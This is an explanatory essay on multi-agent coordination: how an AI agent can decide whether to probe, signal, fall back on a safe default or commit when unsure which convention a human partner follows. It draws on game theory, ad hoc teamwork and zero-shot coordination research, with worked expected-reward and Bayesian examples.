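# What AI agents should do when unsure which convention a human partner follows

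## Conventions, and the ways an agent can be unsure of them

People can do many joint tasks well in more than one way, as long as they all settle on the same way. For example, two people walking towards each other in a narrow corridor can pass equally easily if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left. If one keeps right and the other keeps left, they end up on the same side and block each other.

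Game theorists, who study choices whose outcomes depend on what several people do, write such a case as a payoff matrix. Suppose that getting past is worth 1 to each walker and a blocked corridor is worth 0. In each cell, the first number is the first walker's payoff and the second is the other walker's.

| | Second walker keeps right | Second walker keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| First walker keeps right | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
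| First walker keeps left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two of the four cells are equilibria, meaning that neither walker could have done better by acting differently while the other acted the same. A game like this, with shared interests and at least two equilibria, is a coordination game. Both equilibria have the same payoffs, so the payoffs give neither walker a reason to prefer one side. An agent (here, any robot or program that chooses its own actions) could know the corridor, the goal and every number in the table and still walk into somebody, because it doesn't know what the other walker expects.

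The standard account of how people solve this problem is in the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). Roughly, a convention is a regularity in how members of a group behave when they repeatedly face the same coordination problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the definition's five clauses. Everyone conforms to the regularity. Everyone expects everyone else to conform. They all have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Each prefers that everyone conform, given that at least all but one do. And there is another regularity, incompatible with the first, that each would have preferred everyone to follow, given that at least all but one did. Lewis adds that all of this must be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

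The second and fifth clauses matter most for an agent meeting a stranger. Expectation keeps a convention going, since people who expect others to keep right have a reason to keep right themselves. The fifth clause makes conventions arbitrary. Another convention would have done, so an outsider cannot work out the local one by reasoning about the task. In one of Lewis's examples, a telephone call drops, and one person has to ring back while the other waits. It hardly matters who does which. According to Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, the person who had placed the call rang back in Oberlin, where Lewis grew up.

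Lewis's account is still arguably the received view in philosophy, as *Convention for One* (2026) notes, though critics have disputed nearly every clause. Two criticisms bear on the agent's problem. First, several philosophers think arbitrariness comes in degrees, because some solutions are much likelier to arise than others. If they are right, a stranger's guess can be better than chance. The second criticism concerns the stag hunt, Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Seumas Miller argues that hunting hare cannot be a convention in Lewis's sense, because a hare hunter has no stake in what the other hunter does. For the same reason, hunting hare is tempting when the other hunter is a stranger.

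People can also coordinate without a convention. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Thomas Schelling (1980) gave a series of puzzles to what he called an unscientific sample. In the best known, two people have to meet in New York City without an agreed place or any way to communicate, and each knows that the other is in the same position. More than half of the respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling acknowledged that the choice of place may have reflected the respondents' location in New Haven, Connecticut.

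Schelling called such an answer a focal point, meaning an option that each person expects the other to expect. An option can become focal by being conspicuous or by being the only one of its kind. When Schelling gave people maps on which to find each other, they chose the crossroads if the map had one crossroads and many houses, and most chose the house if it had one house and many crossroads. What stands out also depends on who is looking. Two ordinary people lost on an irregular patch of ground would not think of meeting at its centre of gravity, though two mathematicians might. This limits how far an agent can rely on focal points with a human partner. A robot working from a floor plan may find a feature of the building distinctive even though nobody walking through the building has ever noticed it.

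### Why practice with copies fails with strangers

Researchers often train cooperative agents by self-play, in which an agent's training partners are copies of itself. The agent tries different actions, earns a reward when the pair does well, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In the corridor, both copies begin by stepping left or right roughly at random. Suppose that by luck they pass on the right slightly more often than on the left. Keeping right then earns slightly more reward with this partner, so both copies do it more often, which increases its reward further. Eventually they keep right every time and never collide. A second training run that starts from different random numbers can just as easily end with both copies keeping left.

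Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe almost exactly this case, with robots that swerve to avoid each other. Robots from the same training run coordinate perfectly, but robots from separate runs crash half the time. Treutlein and colleagues also explain why the same method has worked so well in chess, Go and poker. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all optimal policies (complete rules for choosing actions based on observations) are interchangeable, so an optimal chess player loses nothing by meeting an opponent with a different optimal style. In a cooperative game, two policies can each be optimal when paired with copies of themselves but fail when paired with each other.

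Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe the difficulty in terms of symmetry in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Swapping the labels "left" and "right" throughout the corridor problem leaves the problem and its payoffs unchanged. Agents that train together can settle on one side, but nothing makes agents from another training run settle on the same side.

Self-play can produce arbitrary conventions much stranger than a choice of side. Overcooked is a video game in which cooks share a kitchen and have to prepare and deliver orders. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes self-play agents in a research version of the game that put an ingredient on the middle counter as a message to the other cook. An unfamiliar partner sees only an ingredient on a counter, and the pair sometimes stalls completely or repeatedly delivers the wrong recipe.

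Testing agents only with their copies hides all this, so researchers also use cross-play, which pairs agents with partners that were developed separately. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) defines a version in which each independent training run produces a full team. The tester forms a new team with one member from each, then averages the reward over the different ways of assigning members to places. In inter-seed cross-play, a narrower case, every team comes from the same method and only the random starting point (the seed) differs. Chirra and colleagues treat success at inter-seed cross-play as necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with strangers. That seems right, since agents from one method could all share a habit that no human has.

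### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Two lines of research deal with unfamiliar partners, and they require different things of an agent. The older one is ad hoc teamwork, the problem of building an agent that works with new teammates without prior coordination. In 2010 Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, challenged their field to create an agent that could "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which all of them could contribute. In their opening example, a cyclist falls in a foreign park and several strangers run to help, without a common language and without knowing who has a phone or knows first aid.

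They propose a test in which the newcomer does all the adapting and its teammates stay as they were. An evaluator starts with a pool of possible teammates and draws from it a team that can do the task. The agent replaces a randomly chosen member, and the evaluator records how the team does. A rival agent then takes the same place in the same team, and the evaluator repeats the comparison over many tasks and teams. The agent with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool.

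In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) reduce the problem to three assumptions: the agent has had no chance to arrange anything beforehand, it cannot rewrite its teammates' policies, and everyone shares a common objective. Under the second assumption, the agent may still change what its teammates do, but only in ways their policies already allow. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, which have to work together in ordinary language without an agreed protocol.

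Hu and colleagues frame zero-shot coordination as a problem for designers. They imagine several people who build agents separately and know that the agents will eventually have to cooperate, but cannot consult one another about the particular task. Their example is driverless cars from different firms that meet in traffic situations none of the firms foresaw. They ask, "what learning rule should these designers agree on?" A good answer is a general rule that produces agents that are compatible the first time they meet.

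One of their toy games shows how ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination differ. Two players each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. The nine are indistinguishable, so strangers who aim for one of them will match only by luck. The tenth is worth less but is unique, like the single crossroads on Schelling's map. Self-play agents never settle on the tenth lever, because a pair that trains together can always agree on a better one. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an ad hoc agent that has learned the best response to a population of self-play agents (the policy that earns the most with them) will therefore pick at random among the nine. An agent built for zero-shot coordination pulls the tenth, on the assumption that its partner's designer reasoned the same way. Each choice suits the agent's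 own partners but would do badly with the other agent's partners.

The boundary between zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork has since blurred. The original definition of zero-shot coordination required test partners to come from the same learning algorithm. As *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) recounts, later work allowed partners from other methods and then people, which brings it close to ad hoc teamwork. Mirsky and colleagues classify zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all the agents receive identical rewards. Treutlein and colleagues proved that designers who may share an entire algorithm can do best by building an arbitrary tie-breaking rule into it, which amounts to agreeing on a convention in advance. They would therefore let designers share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds.

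Chirra and colleagues, by contrast, extend the problem to partners who have the same written conventions but have never trained together, because people do agree on conventions in advance. Players of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which nobody can see their own hand, often adopt a published system for reading one another's hints, and strangers at a pickup soccer game settle who goes in goal. An agent that shares written conventions with its partner has much less to guess. The problem is harder when a human partner surely expects something but has not said what it is.

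### What the agent may not know

An agent can be unsure of a convention in several ways. In the simplest case, it does not know which convention its partner follows. For example, everyone in a building keeps to the same side of the corridor, including the person now approaching, but the agent does not know which side. One clear look at the person's path may be enough to find out.

An agent can also be unsure whether its partner can switch conventions. A fixed-convention partner follows one convention whatever the agent does. Examples are the old software described by Stone and colleagues, which nobody can alter any longer, and a person who has kept right for forty years and is reading a phone. An adaptive partner can move between at least two conventions in response to the agent. The two are hard to tell apart while coordination succeeds, because someone who keeps right out of habit behaves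 the same as someone who keeps right because the agent did. An adaptive partner doesn't have to learn. In Mirsky and colleagues' example of flocking, each member follows an unchanging rule, yet the newcomer's movements steer it.

There may also be no convention to discover. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* describes a driver in an unfamiliar country who comes to a junction. The local practice might be that whoever is going to arrive first keeps going, that traffic on the lesser road gives way, or that a driver coming from the left gives way to one from the right. All three have been conventions somewhere. The driver has to work out whether any such rule is in force before asking which one it is. On Lewis's account, as Lepore and Stone describe it, people at a first encounter do whatever occurs to them, and sometimes it works. That success becomes a precedent, and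 after enough successes they expect the same of each other. An agent that arrives early in this process and searches for its partner's rule may read a pattern into chance. Its own first move could also become the precedent.

Last, an agent may be unsure what its partner believes about it. Philosophers distinguish common knowledge from mutual knowledge, which requires only that each party know the thing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* explains, mutual knowledge implies nothing about what each party thinks the others know. Suppose a robot and a person both know that the rule in their building is to keep left. The person assumes that the robot is new and still has its factory settings, expects it to keep right, and steps right to accommodate it. They collide, although both knew the rule. A partner may not even regard the agent as something that coordinates. Stone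 and colleagues allow for teammates who are unaware of being on a team, and plenty of people would walk round a robot as they would a trolley.

What an agent should do depends on how likely it thinks each possibility is and how bad a collision would be, but it has only a few options. It can probe, choosing an action partly to see how the partner reacts. It can signal or ask, using a movement or a sentence to tell the partner what it knows or intends, or to prompt the partner to do the same. It can fall back on a safe default, a policy that works without any shared arbitrary convention, such as stopping against the wall until the other person has passed. Or it can commit to one convention so that the partner can adjust.

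## Comparing the choices by expected reward

An agent can compare its options by expected reward. For each option, it multiplies the reward of each possible outcome by the chance of that outcome and adds up the results. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a small game that suits this comparison well, because the agent can either send a signal thatloses no reward but needs a shared convention, or make a move that reduces the reward but needs no convention. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) calls the game Cat and Dog.

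Alice and Bob share all rewards. A wall separates them, and an animal on Alice's side is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Alice moves first. She can bail, which earns 1 and ends the game. She can remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, which subtracts 5 from their reward. Or she can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, neither of which affects the reward. Bob then either names the animal, which earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or bails, which earns 0.5. Bob may read an unlit bulb as a message too, so Alice can't avoid signaling by leaving the light off.

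Let p be the chance that Bob reads the light as Alice intends, and suppose that he always guesses. Signalling is then worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Revealing the animal is worth −5 + 10 = 5, whatever Bob thinks the light means. Signalling beats revealing only if p is above 0.75, so the chance of a misreading must be below a quarter. That limit is the penalty for removing the wall (5) divided by the difference in reward between a right and a wrong guess (20). At p = 0.5, signalling is worth 0, which is less than Alice would get by bailing.

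Bob's threshold is much lower than Alice's. Once he is looking at the bulb, his only alternative to guessing is to bail for a reward of 0.5, so he should guess if he is more than 52.5% confident in his reading. If his confidence is between 52.5% and 75%, he should still guess, even though Alice should not have sent the signal. If he sometimes bails instead, signalling has a lower expected reward. For example, if he bails a fifth of the time, Alice should signal only if p is above about 0.81.

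Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents by self-play and then mixed the pairs. The agents scored 10 in about half the new pairings and −10 in the others, as expected for p = 0.5. Agents trained with their proposed method removed the wall and scored 5 with every partner. A third group, trained to do well with a partner that acts at random, bailed. That was correct for such a partner, because a random Bob will often ignore the animal in front of him. Removing the wall requires no arbitrary convention, but Bob must look and then say what he sees. If he does this with probability r and otherwise guesses wrong, the expected reward is 20r − 15, which is better than bailing only when r is above 0.8.

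### When the same partners play again

In a single round, Alice has no chance to use what she learns. Suppose instead that she plays N rounds with the same Bob. Hayler and colleagues test language models on a ten-round version with levers instead of animals. The break-even calculation here is a simple extension of the payoffs, not a result from their paper.

The comparison assumes that Bob is a fixed-convention partner with one of two codes (lit means cat, or lit means dog), and that he always guesses and never misapplies his code. It also assumes that both players see the result of each round, that Alice can change her code immediately, and that a reward in the last round counts as much as one in the first.

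Alice tries a code in round one. If it works, she keeps it and earns 10N in total. If it fails, she loses 10, switches to the other code and earns 10 in each remaining round, for a total of 10N − 20. At p = 0.5 the average of the two is 10(N − 1). Revealing every time earns 5N. The test pays when

10(N − 1) > 5N, which means N > 2.

The policies tie when there are exactly two rounds, because testing gives up an expected 5 in the first round and gains 5 in every later one. Over ten rounds, testing earns 90 on average, or 80 if the first signal fails, while always revealing earns 50. If Alice is going to test at all, she should do it in the first round, because each round of delay loses her another 5.

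She only needs to know the expected number of rounds, not the exact N, because both totals increase linearly with N. If the chance of another round is always the same, testing has the higher expected reward when that chance is above 50%.

So an agent that doesn't know Bob's code should remove the wall if they will meet only once, but experiment with signals if they will play together many times. It over-coordinates if it signals to a stranger in a one-off game using a code the stranger may not share, and under-coordinates if it removes the wall ten times in a row when one failed signal would have revealed Bob's code.

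### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In Cat and Dog, the two codes are equally good. Often, though, one way of coordinating is better than another if both partners follow it but worse if only one does. The stag hunt is the standard example. The payoffs below are from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), with the first hunter's payoff first.

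| | Second hunter hunts stag | Second hunter hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunter hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First hunter hunts hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. The stag equilibrium is payoff dominant because both players earn more there. If q is the chance that the partner hunts stag, the expected reward is 4q for hunting stag and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, for hunting hare. Stag is therefore the better choice only if q is above two thirds. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to do either should hunt hare, for an expected 2.5 against 2, which makes the hare equilibrium risk dominant.

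John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced both ideas, held in 1988 that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Harsanyi switched to risk dominance in 1995, and some theory supports his later view. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) summarises a line of work in which small but persistent shocks to a population's behaviour lead it to the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run.

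People don't follow either rule consistently. In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) had 70 undergraduates play 16 stag hunts side by side for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. In the game with the same two-thirds threshold as the matrix above, 44% chose stag in the first round and 10% in the last. This decline seems to support risk dominance, but in the last round students chose stag less often in a game where it was narrowly risk dominant (40%) than in one where hare was risk dominant by a wide margin (50%).

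People did hunt stag more often when they could be less sure of their partner and still do better, on average, by hunting stag. Dal Bó and colleagues measure this by the highest chance of the partner hunting hare at which stag is still the better choice, which is one third in the matrix above. The pattern held both in their new experiment and in data from 970 participants in eight earlier ones. *To Catch a Stag* (Jagau, 2024) likewise found that payoff dominance and risk dominance each affect people's choices independently.

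Many more people hunted stag when Dal Bó and colleagues gave them one of the games alone than when the same game was one of 16. To estimate q, an agent therefore needs to know something about how people behave in that setting, as well as the payoff matrix.

Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance completely solves Alice's problem. Payoff dominance favours signalling, since a shared code earns 10 and revealing earns 5, but it gives her no reason to pick one code over the other. At even odds, revealing is the better choice for the same reason that hare is in the stag hunt.

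### Where the probability comes from

All these thresholds are only as reliable as the estimate of p. One argument for p = 0.5 is that the game is symmetric, as in the corridor. Swapping "cat" and "dog" leaves it unchanged, so the rules favour neither code. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) sets out this symmetry formally.

But players usually have more to go on than the rules. For example, "cat" comes before "dog" alphabetically, so the cat might seem to go with whichever state of the bulb comes first. In German the order is reversed, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*. Hayler and colleagues recorded a game in which one language model, playing Alice, treated a lit bulb as usually meaning the cat, while another, playing Bob, treated the dog as the natural meaning. An agent that finds a code obvious has only weak evidence about p unless it also has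 reason to think that its partner finds the code obvious.

One of their variants removes such cues. Alice presses a button marked "apple" or "banana", and Bob sees a square or a circle. A random rule, hidden from both players and fixed for the whole game, links buttons to shapes. Alice never sees the shape and Bob never sees the button, so p is exactly 0.5 in the first round, however alike the two players are.

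Outside such designs, records of earlier partners are the best source for estimating p. If eight out of ten earlier partners read the light as Alice intends, she might put p at about 0.8, just over the threshold. But ten partners are too few to rule out 0.7, and at 0.7 she should remove the wall. She can update her estimate during an interaction using Bayesian inference, the standard method for revising probabilities on new evidence.

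An agent with no records might give every possibility equal weight, but the weights then depend on how it lists the possibilities. A robot in a corridor that considers "keeps left" and "keeps right" gives each a probability of one half. If it adds "stops and waits", each gets one third, though the robot has learned nothing about the person coming towards it.

### Choosing without a prior

When no prior (a starting set of probabilities) seems defensible, the agent can use a rule that doesn't need one. Sinn (1980) lists the classical candidates. Abraham Wald's rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. Jürg Niehans and Leonard Savage's rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between what the agent got and the most it could have got with that partner. Leonid Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes.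 For Alice's signal, with weight a on the best outcome, this average is 20a − 10. That is the earlier formula with a, the degree of optimism, in place of p, so Hurwicz's rule doesn't seem to spare the agent from choosing a number.

If the only possible Bobs are the two with opposite codes, the worst-case rule and the regret rule both favour revealing in a single round. The rules favour different choices when a less helpful Bob is also possible, such as the third Bob in the table below, who bails whatever Alice does.

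| Alice's choice | Bob shares her code | Bob has the opposite code | Bob always bails | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 10 | −10 | 0.5 | −10 | 20 |
| Reveal | 5 | 5 | −4.5 | −4.5 | 5.5 |
| Bail | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The regret is 20 because Alice could have earned 10 from the second Bob by using the other code. Under the worst-case rule, Alice now bails because of a Bob with whom she could never earn more than 1. Under the regret rule, she still removes the wall, since her choice makes little difference to her reward with that Bob.

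The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that an agent can always assign probabilities, and that rules that do without them are all terrible. The table gives this view some support. Under the worst-case rule, Alice bails even if only one Bob in a million behaves like the third. By expected reward, she should reveal unless the chance of meeting the third Bob is above about 42%. She only needs some idea of whether that chance is above or below 42%, and whether p is above or below 0.75. If an agent can say with any confidence which side of the threshold the probability is on, using a rough prior seems better than using none.

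Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, compared the rules as ways to train agents. One agent trained equally often with every partner in a pool, which amounts to maximising expected reward when all partners are equally likely. A second agent's training shifted towards the partners with whom it scored lowest, and a third's shifted towards those with whom its regret was highest.

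The first test was a three-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. With the nine training partners, the worst-case agent never scored below 3, the total for three rounds of mutual defection. The equal-weights agent's lowest score was 2, but its average was higher, at 8.54 against 7.69. Training for the worst case meant facing a partner that always defected, so the worst-case agent never learned how to play with one that cooperated. The regret agent was in between on both measures, with a lowest score of 2.26 and an average of 8.23.

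In a cooking game with unfamiliar partners, the worst-case agent did best even on average, scoring 196 against 172 for the regret agent and 151 for the equal-weights agent. This is weaker evidence for the worst-case rule than it looks. Villin and colleagues suggest that concentrating on difficult partners may have made training more efficient, and that their estimates of the best possible score, which regret depends on, may have been too rough. The partners were also all programs rather than people.

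Villin and colleagues recommend the worst-case rule when a result below some level is unacceptable, as in surgery. *ROTATE* (2025) argues that a designer who doesn't know who the partners will be should minimise the largest regret, but only over competent teammates. That restriction seems sensible for most work with people, because it stops the agent from planning its whole policy around someone who won't cooperate on any terms.

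### What changes the answer

The two-round break-even depends on the payoffs and on what happens after a failure. Each row below changes one thing in the repeated game and keeps p at 0.5.

| Change to the repeated game | Testing beats always revealing when |
|---|---|
| None | N > 2 |
| Revealing costs 1 instead of 5 | N > 10 |
| A wrong guess loses 100 instead of 10 | N > 11 |
| A failure ends the game | never |
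| Alice and Bob both switch codes after a failure, and miss once more | N > 4 |
| Bob ignores the light after a failure, so Alice goes back to revealing | N > 3 |

The number of future rounds matters in every row but one. A delivery robot that meets each pedestrian once gains little from testing which convention that person follows, while a robot in somebody's kitchen has years to make up for the reward it loses during a test.

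A larger loss from a wrong guess takes longer to recover, and it also means Alice must be surer of how Bob reads the light before she relies on it, even in a single round. If a wrong guess lost 1,000, she would have to be more than 99.5% sure.

Reversibility can matter more than the size of the loss. When a failure ends the game, testing a convention at even odds is never worthwhile, no matter how many rounds remain, because Alice has a 50% chance of losing them all. Hayler and colleagues built a game like this called Brittle Bridge, in which two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both are on it for more than one turn in a row. Each turn subtracts 1 from the reward, while a collapse subtracts 1,000 and ends the game, so players can't learn who goes first by trial and error. A robot faces the same problem if a person switches it off after one collision.

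Testing is less attractive when communication reduces the reward only slightly. If removing the wall reduces Alice's reward by only 1, she may as well do it every time unless she expects more than ten rounds. Bob learns only about today's animal when she removes the wall, so she has to do it again tomorrow. If the rules let her ask which code he uses, for a one-off deduction of c, she would earn 10N − c, and asking would beat testing whenever c was below 10.

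A partner who adapts can help or hurt. If Bob changes his code after a failure and Alice keeps hers, they lose no more than if she had changed and he hadn't. If both change, their codes mismatch again, and testing takes four rounds to break even instead of three. Bob may also give up on the light, but testing still breaks even after three rounds because Alice can go back to removing the wall.

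## Learning a partner's convention by watching and by probing

An agent can update its estimate of its partner's convention during an interaction. Everything the partner does is evidence about that convention, and the agent can use that evidence before it has to rely on the estimate.

Suppose a robot sees a person coming down the corridor. The person will move to one side now, while still far off, and again when the two meet. The robot considers three types of person: one who keeps right and moves right 90% of the time, one who keeps left and moves right 10% of the time, and one who has no rule and is equally likely to move either way. From earlier encounters, the robot gives these types probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in that order. Getting past scores 1 and a blocked corridor scores 0, as before. Stopping against the wall scores 0.7 because it always works but takes longer.

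At first, the chance that the person moves right is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58, so the robot does better to stop than to keep right. Then the person moves right. Bayes' rule multiplies each type's probability by the chance that this type would move right, then divides each product by the total, 0.58, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

| Type | Probability before | Chance of moving right | Product | Probability after |
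|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps right | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Keeps left | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| No rule | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The chance that the person moves right again is now 0.79, so keeping right has become the robot's best choice given its belief. If the person had moved left instead, the chance of a second move to the left would have been 0.71, and keeping left would have been only slightly better than stopping.

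Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy call this the type-based method in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015). Each type is a program that takes everything that has happened so far and returns a probability for each action the partner could take next. A type can therefore describe a partner who learns or adapts as well as one with a fixed habit. The types can come from an expert, records of earlier partners or the task description. The idea goes back to Harsanyi, who used types in 1967 to model what players know privately about themselves.

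The general algorithm that Albrecht and colleagues study also plans ahead. It expands a tree of possible futures, weights each one by the agent's current beliefs, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff over the whole interaction. The tree grows exponentially with depth, so practical versions stop at a fixed depth or sample only some branches.

They prove that the agent's predictions eventually become as accurate as one likes if the partner's type never changes, the true type is among the candidates, and no candidate starts with a probability of zero. This guarantee is not much help to a robot that has only three seconds to avoid a collision. In their experiments, the choice of prior also had a significant effect on long-term payoffs, and the size of the effect depended on how far ahead the agent planned.

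The first condition fails if the partner switches types. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the partner is randomly one or the other in each round. Once the agent has seen both actions, it has ruled out both types, and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. To avoid this, Albrecht and colleagues add the likelihoods of the partner's actions over time instead of multiplying them. This method handles the switching partner but can misjudge a steady one. If the partner always plays A and the rival candidate plays A half the time, the agent's belief in the correct type settles at two thirds, however long it watches. Mirsky and colleagues describe two other remedies, letting beliefs drift back towards the prior and looking for the moment when the partner changed.

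### Recognising a partner from past experience

Somebody has to write or learn a program for each type, which is difficult in a game like robot soccer. PLASTIC, published by Samuel Barrett and colleagues in 2017, uses stored experience instead. In the version that Mirsky and colleagues call PLASTIC-Policy, the agent keeps records of its play with each team it knows and a policy that suits that team. Whenever the situation changes, it finds the most similar earlier situation in each team's records and compares what followed it with what has just happened. The agent considers a team more probable the more closely the two match. Another version, PLASTIC-Model, adjusts its stored models to fit a newcomer. Barrett's group took some of the agent's teammates from a programming assignment for a large class, which gave the agent a more varied set of partners than one researcher would probably have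 written.

PLASTIC needs a full view of the game, but *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) does not. Its agent plays two grid games, one about foraging and one about cornering prey, and sees only a five-by-five patch around itself. The agent first trains a separate policy for each known combination of team and task. A recurrent neural network (one with a memory) then learns to identify the combination from the agent's own actions and observations. During play, the agent averages the stored policies, weighting each by the probability the network assigns to its combination.

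Ribeiro and colleagues scored the agents on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the teammate the agent replaced gets 1. Two versions of the agent reached 0.90 or more in 21 of 24 comparisons. The three exceptions were all on the larger grid, in tests where the agent knew the team but had to identify the "task", which here means an arbitrary convention about which teammate approaches the target from which compass direction.

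The scale also makes the exceptions look milder than they were. In the prey game, a score of 0.85 meant an average of 79 steps, compared with 12 for the original teammate, because scores were relative to a random policy that needed 458. Yet the network recognised directions more easily than teams. Ribeiro and colleagues infer that being certain of the task matters more, which fits the idea that a wrong guess about an arbitrary convention is especially harmful until it is corrected.

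Averaging policies may be part of the trouble. In the corridor, the best responses to the three types are to keep right, to keep left and to stop. Before the person's first move, an agent that averages these responses keeps right 50% of the time, keeps left 30% and stops 20%, for an expected reward of about 0.56. Always stopping earns 0.7. The best response to the agent's whole belief can be a safe default, like stopping here, that an averaging agent seldom chooses.

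In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, by Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), the agent selects one policy at a time. The researchers train a pool of partners, group those that do well together in cross-play, and train a specialist policy for each group. To choose a specialist for a new partner, the agent uses networks that predict what the partner intends to do next, such as fetch an onion. One network is trained for each group, and a general network is trained on all the groups. The agent picks the specialist for the group whose network's predictions are closest to the general network's. At the start of an episode, the agent has not yet observed the partner, so it picks a specialist at random.

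They use specialists because a single agent trained with everyone may learn a compromise that suits nobody well. They show this in a 16-round game related to Cat and Dog, in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob learns the true number after each round, so he could work out her code. As the pool of training Alices grew, a single Bob trained with all of them fell behind a Bob that identified Alice and used the matching specialist.

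In Overcooked, Ni and colleagues' selecting agent matched or beat the single agent in six of seven kitchens with a full view, and in all seven with a restricted view. The partners were new to it, but they were trained programs rather than people. A competing agent that used Bayesian updating more often chose the same action as the agent the partner had trained with, yet it scored lower on average, which suggests that some mistakes about a partner matter much more than others.

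Watching is harder still when the partner moves out of sight. The agent in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) continually estimates where an unseen partner is. It also makes separate estimates of what the partner will do in the next few steps and what it tends to do over a longer period. The training data include the partner's true positions and actions, but the agent works without them after training. With 12 unfamiliar programs as partners, it scored 249 on an open layout and 126 on a ring-shaped one, compared with 166 and 77 for the best earlier method. On a third layout the lead was only 25.4 to 24.0, well within the margin of error. Some of the gains come from better training partners, because the method also changes how those partners are generated.

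### Separating the task from the convention

An agent with a new partner shouldn't have to relearn the whole task. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, compare this to playing basketball with a new friend, who may use different hand signals but dribbles the same way.

In one example, two players choose among four levers and must both pull the same good lever. In situation A, only lever 1 is good. In situation B, levers 2 and 4 are equally good, so each pair has to settle on one of them. After playing with many partners, an agent can see which part of its behaviour comes from the rules and which from a convention, because everyone pulls lever 1 in situation A, while in situation B some pull lever 2 and others lever 4.

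Shih and colleagues build this distinction into the agent's neural network, which has one task module shared across all partners and a separate module for each partner. The task module and the current partner's module each assign probabilities to the actions, and the agent multiplies the two sets and rescales the result to sum to 1. An extra training term pulls the task module towards the average of the agent's best responses to all its partners. In the example, the task module therefore puts nearly all its weight on lever 1 in situation A and divides it between levers 2 and 4 in situation B.

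For a new partner, the agent keeps the task module and starts a new partner module. The task module already gives the right action in situation A and narrows the choice in situation B from four levers to two. If the task changes but the partner doesn't, the agent keeps the partner module. A pair that settled on lever 2 in situation B can then keep pulling it, even if a different lever is now the good one in situation A.

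The model treats a partner's choices in different situations as independent, but people are surely more consistent. Someone who keeps right in corridors probably keeps right on the stairs too, yet an agent using this model would have to learn the two habits separately. The agent also needs to know which partner it is working with, so that it can use the right module.

### What watching cannot settle

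Bayes' rule compares the candidate conventions only with one another, so if none of them describes the partner, the agent can still become nearly certain that one of them does.

Suppose the corridor robot omits the third type and gives "keeps right" and "keeps left" equal probability. The person actually has no rule, and over four moves goes right three times and left once. This sequence is 81 times as likely under "keeps right" as under "keeps left", so the robot becomes 98.8% sure that the person keeps right. It expects another move to the right with probability 0.89, but the true probability is 0.5. Four random moves split unevenly 62.5% of the time, and each time the robot becomes at least 98.8% sure of a rule the person doesn't have.

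Ribeiro and colleagues exclude entirely new teammates, so their results don't apply to this problem. Albrecht and colleagues propose a statistical test that an agent can run during the interaction to check whether a given type could plausibly have produced the partner's actions. The test needs enough moves to be useful. Someone who keeps right 90% of the time should go left about four times in 40 moves, so 20 moves to the left would be strong evidence against that type. Over four moves, the same person has a 34% chance of going left at least once, so the robot can't conclude anything from one move to the left. A simple precaution is to include from the start a type that follows no rule, which stops the robot from reading too much into a few moves.

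The other failure can happen even when the true type is on the list. Partners of two different types may act the same way in every situation so far, as fixed-convention and adaptive partners can while coordination succeeds. Each observation then multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so the odds between the two types stay at their starting value however long the robot watches.

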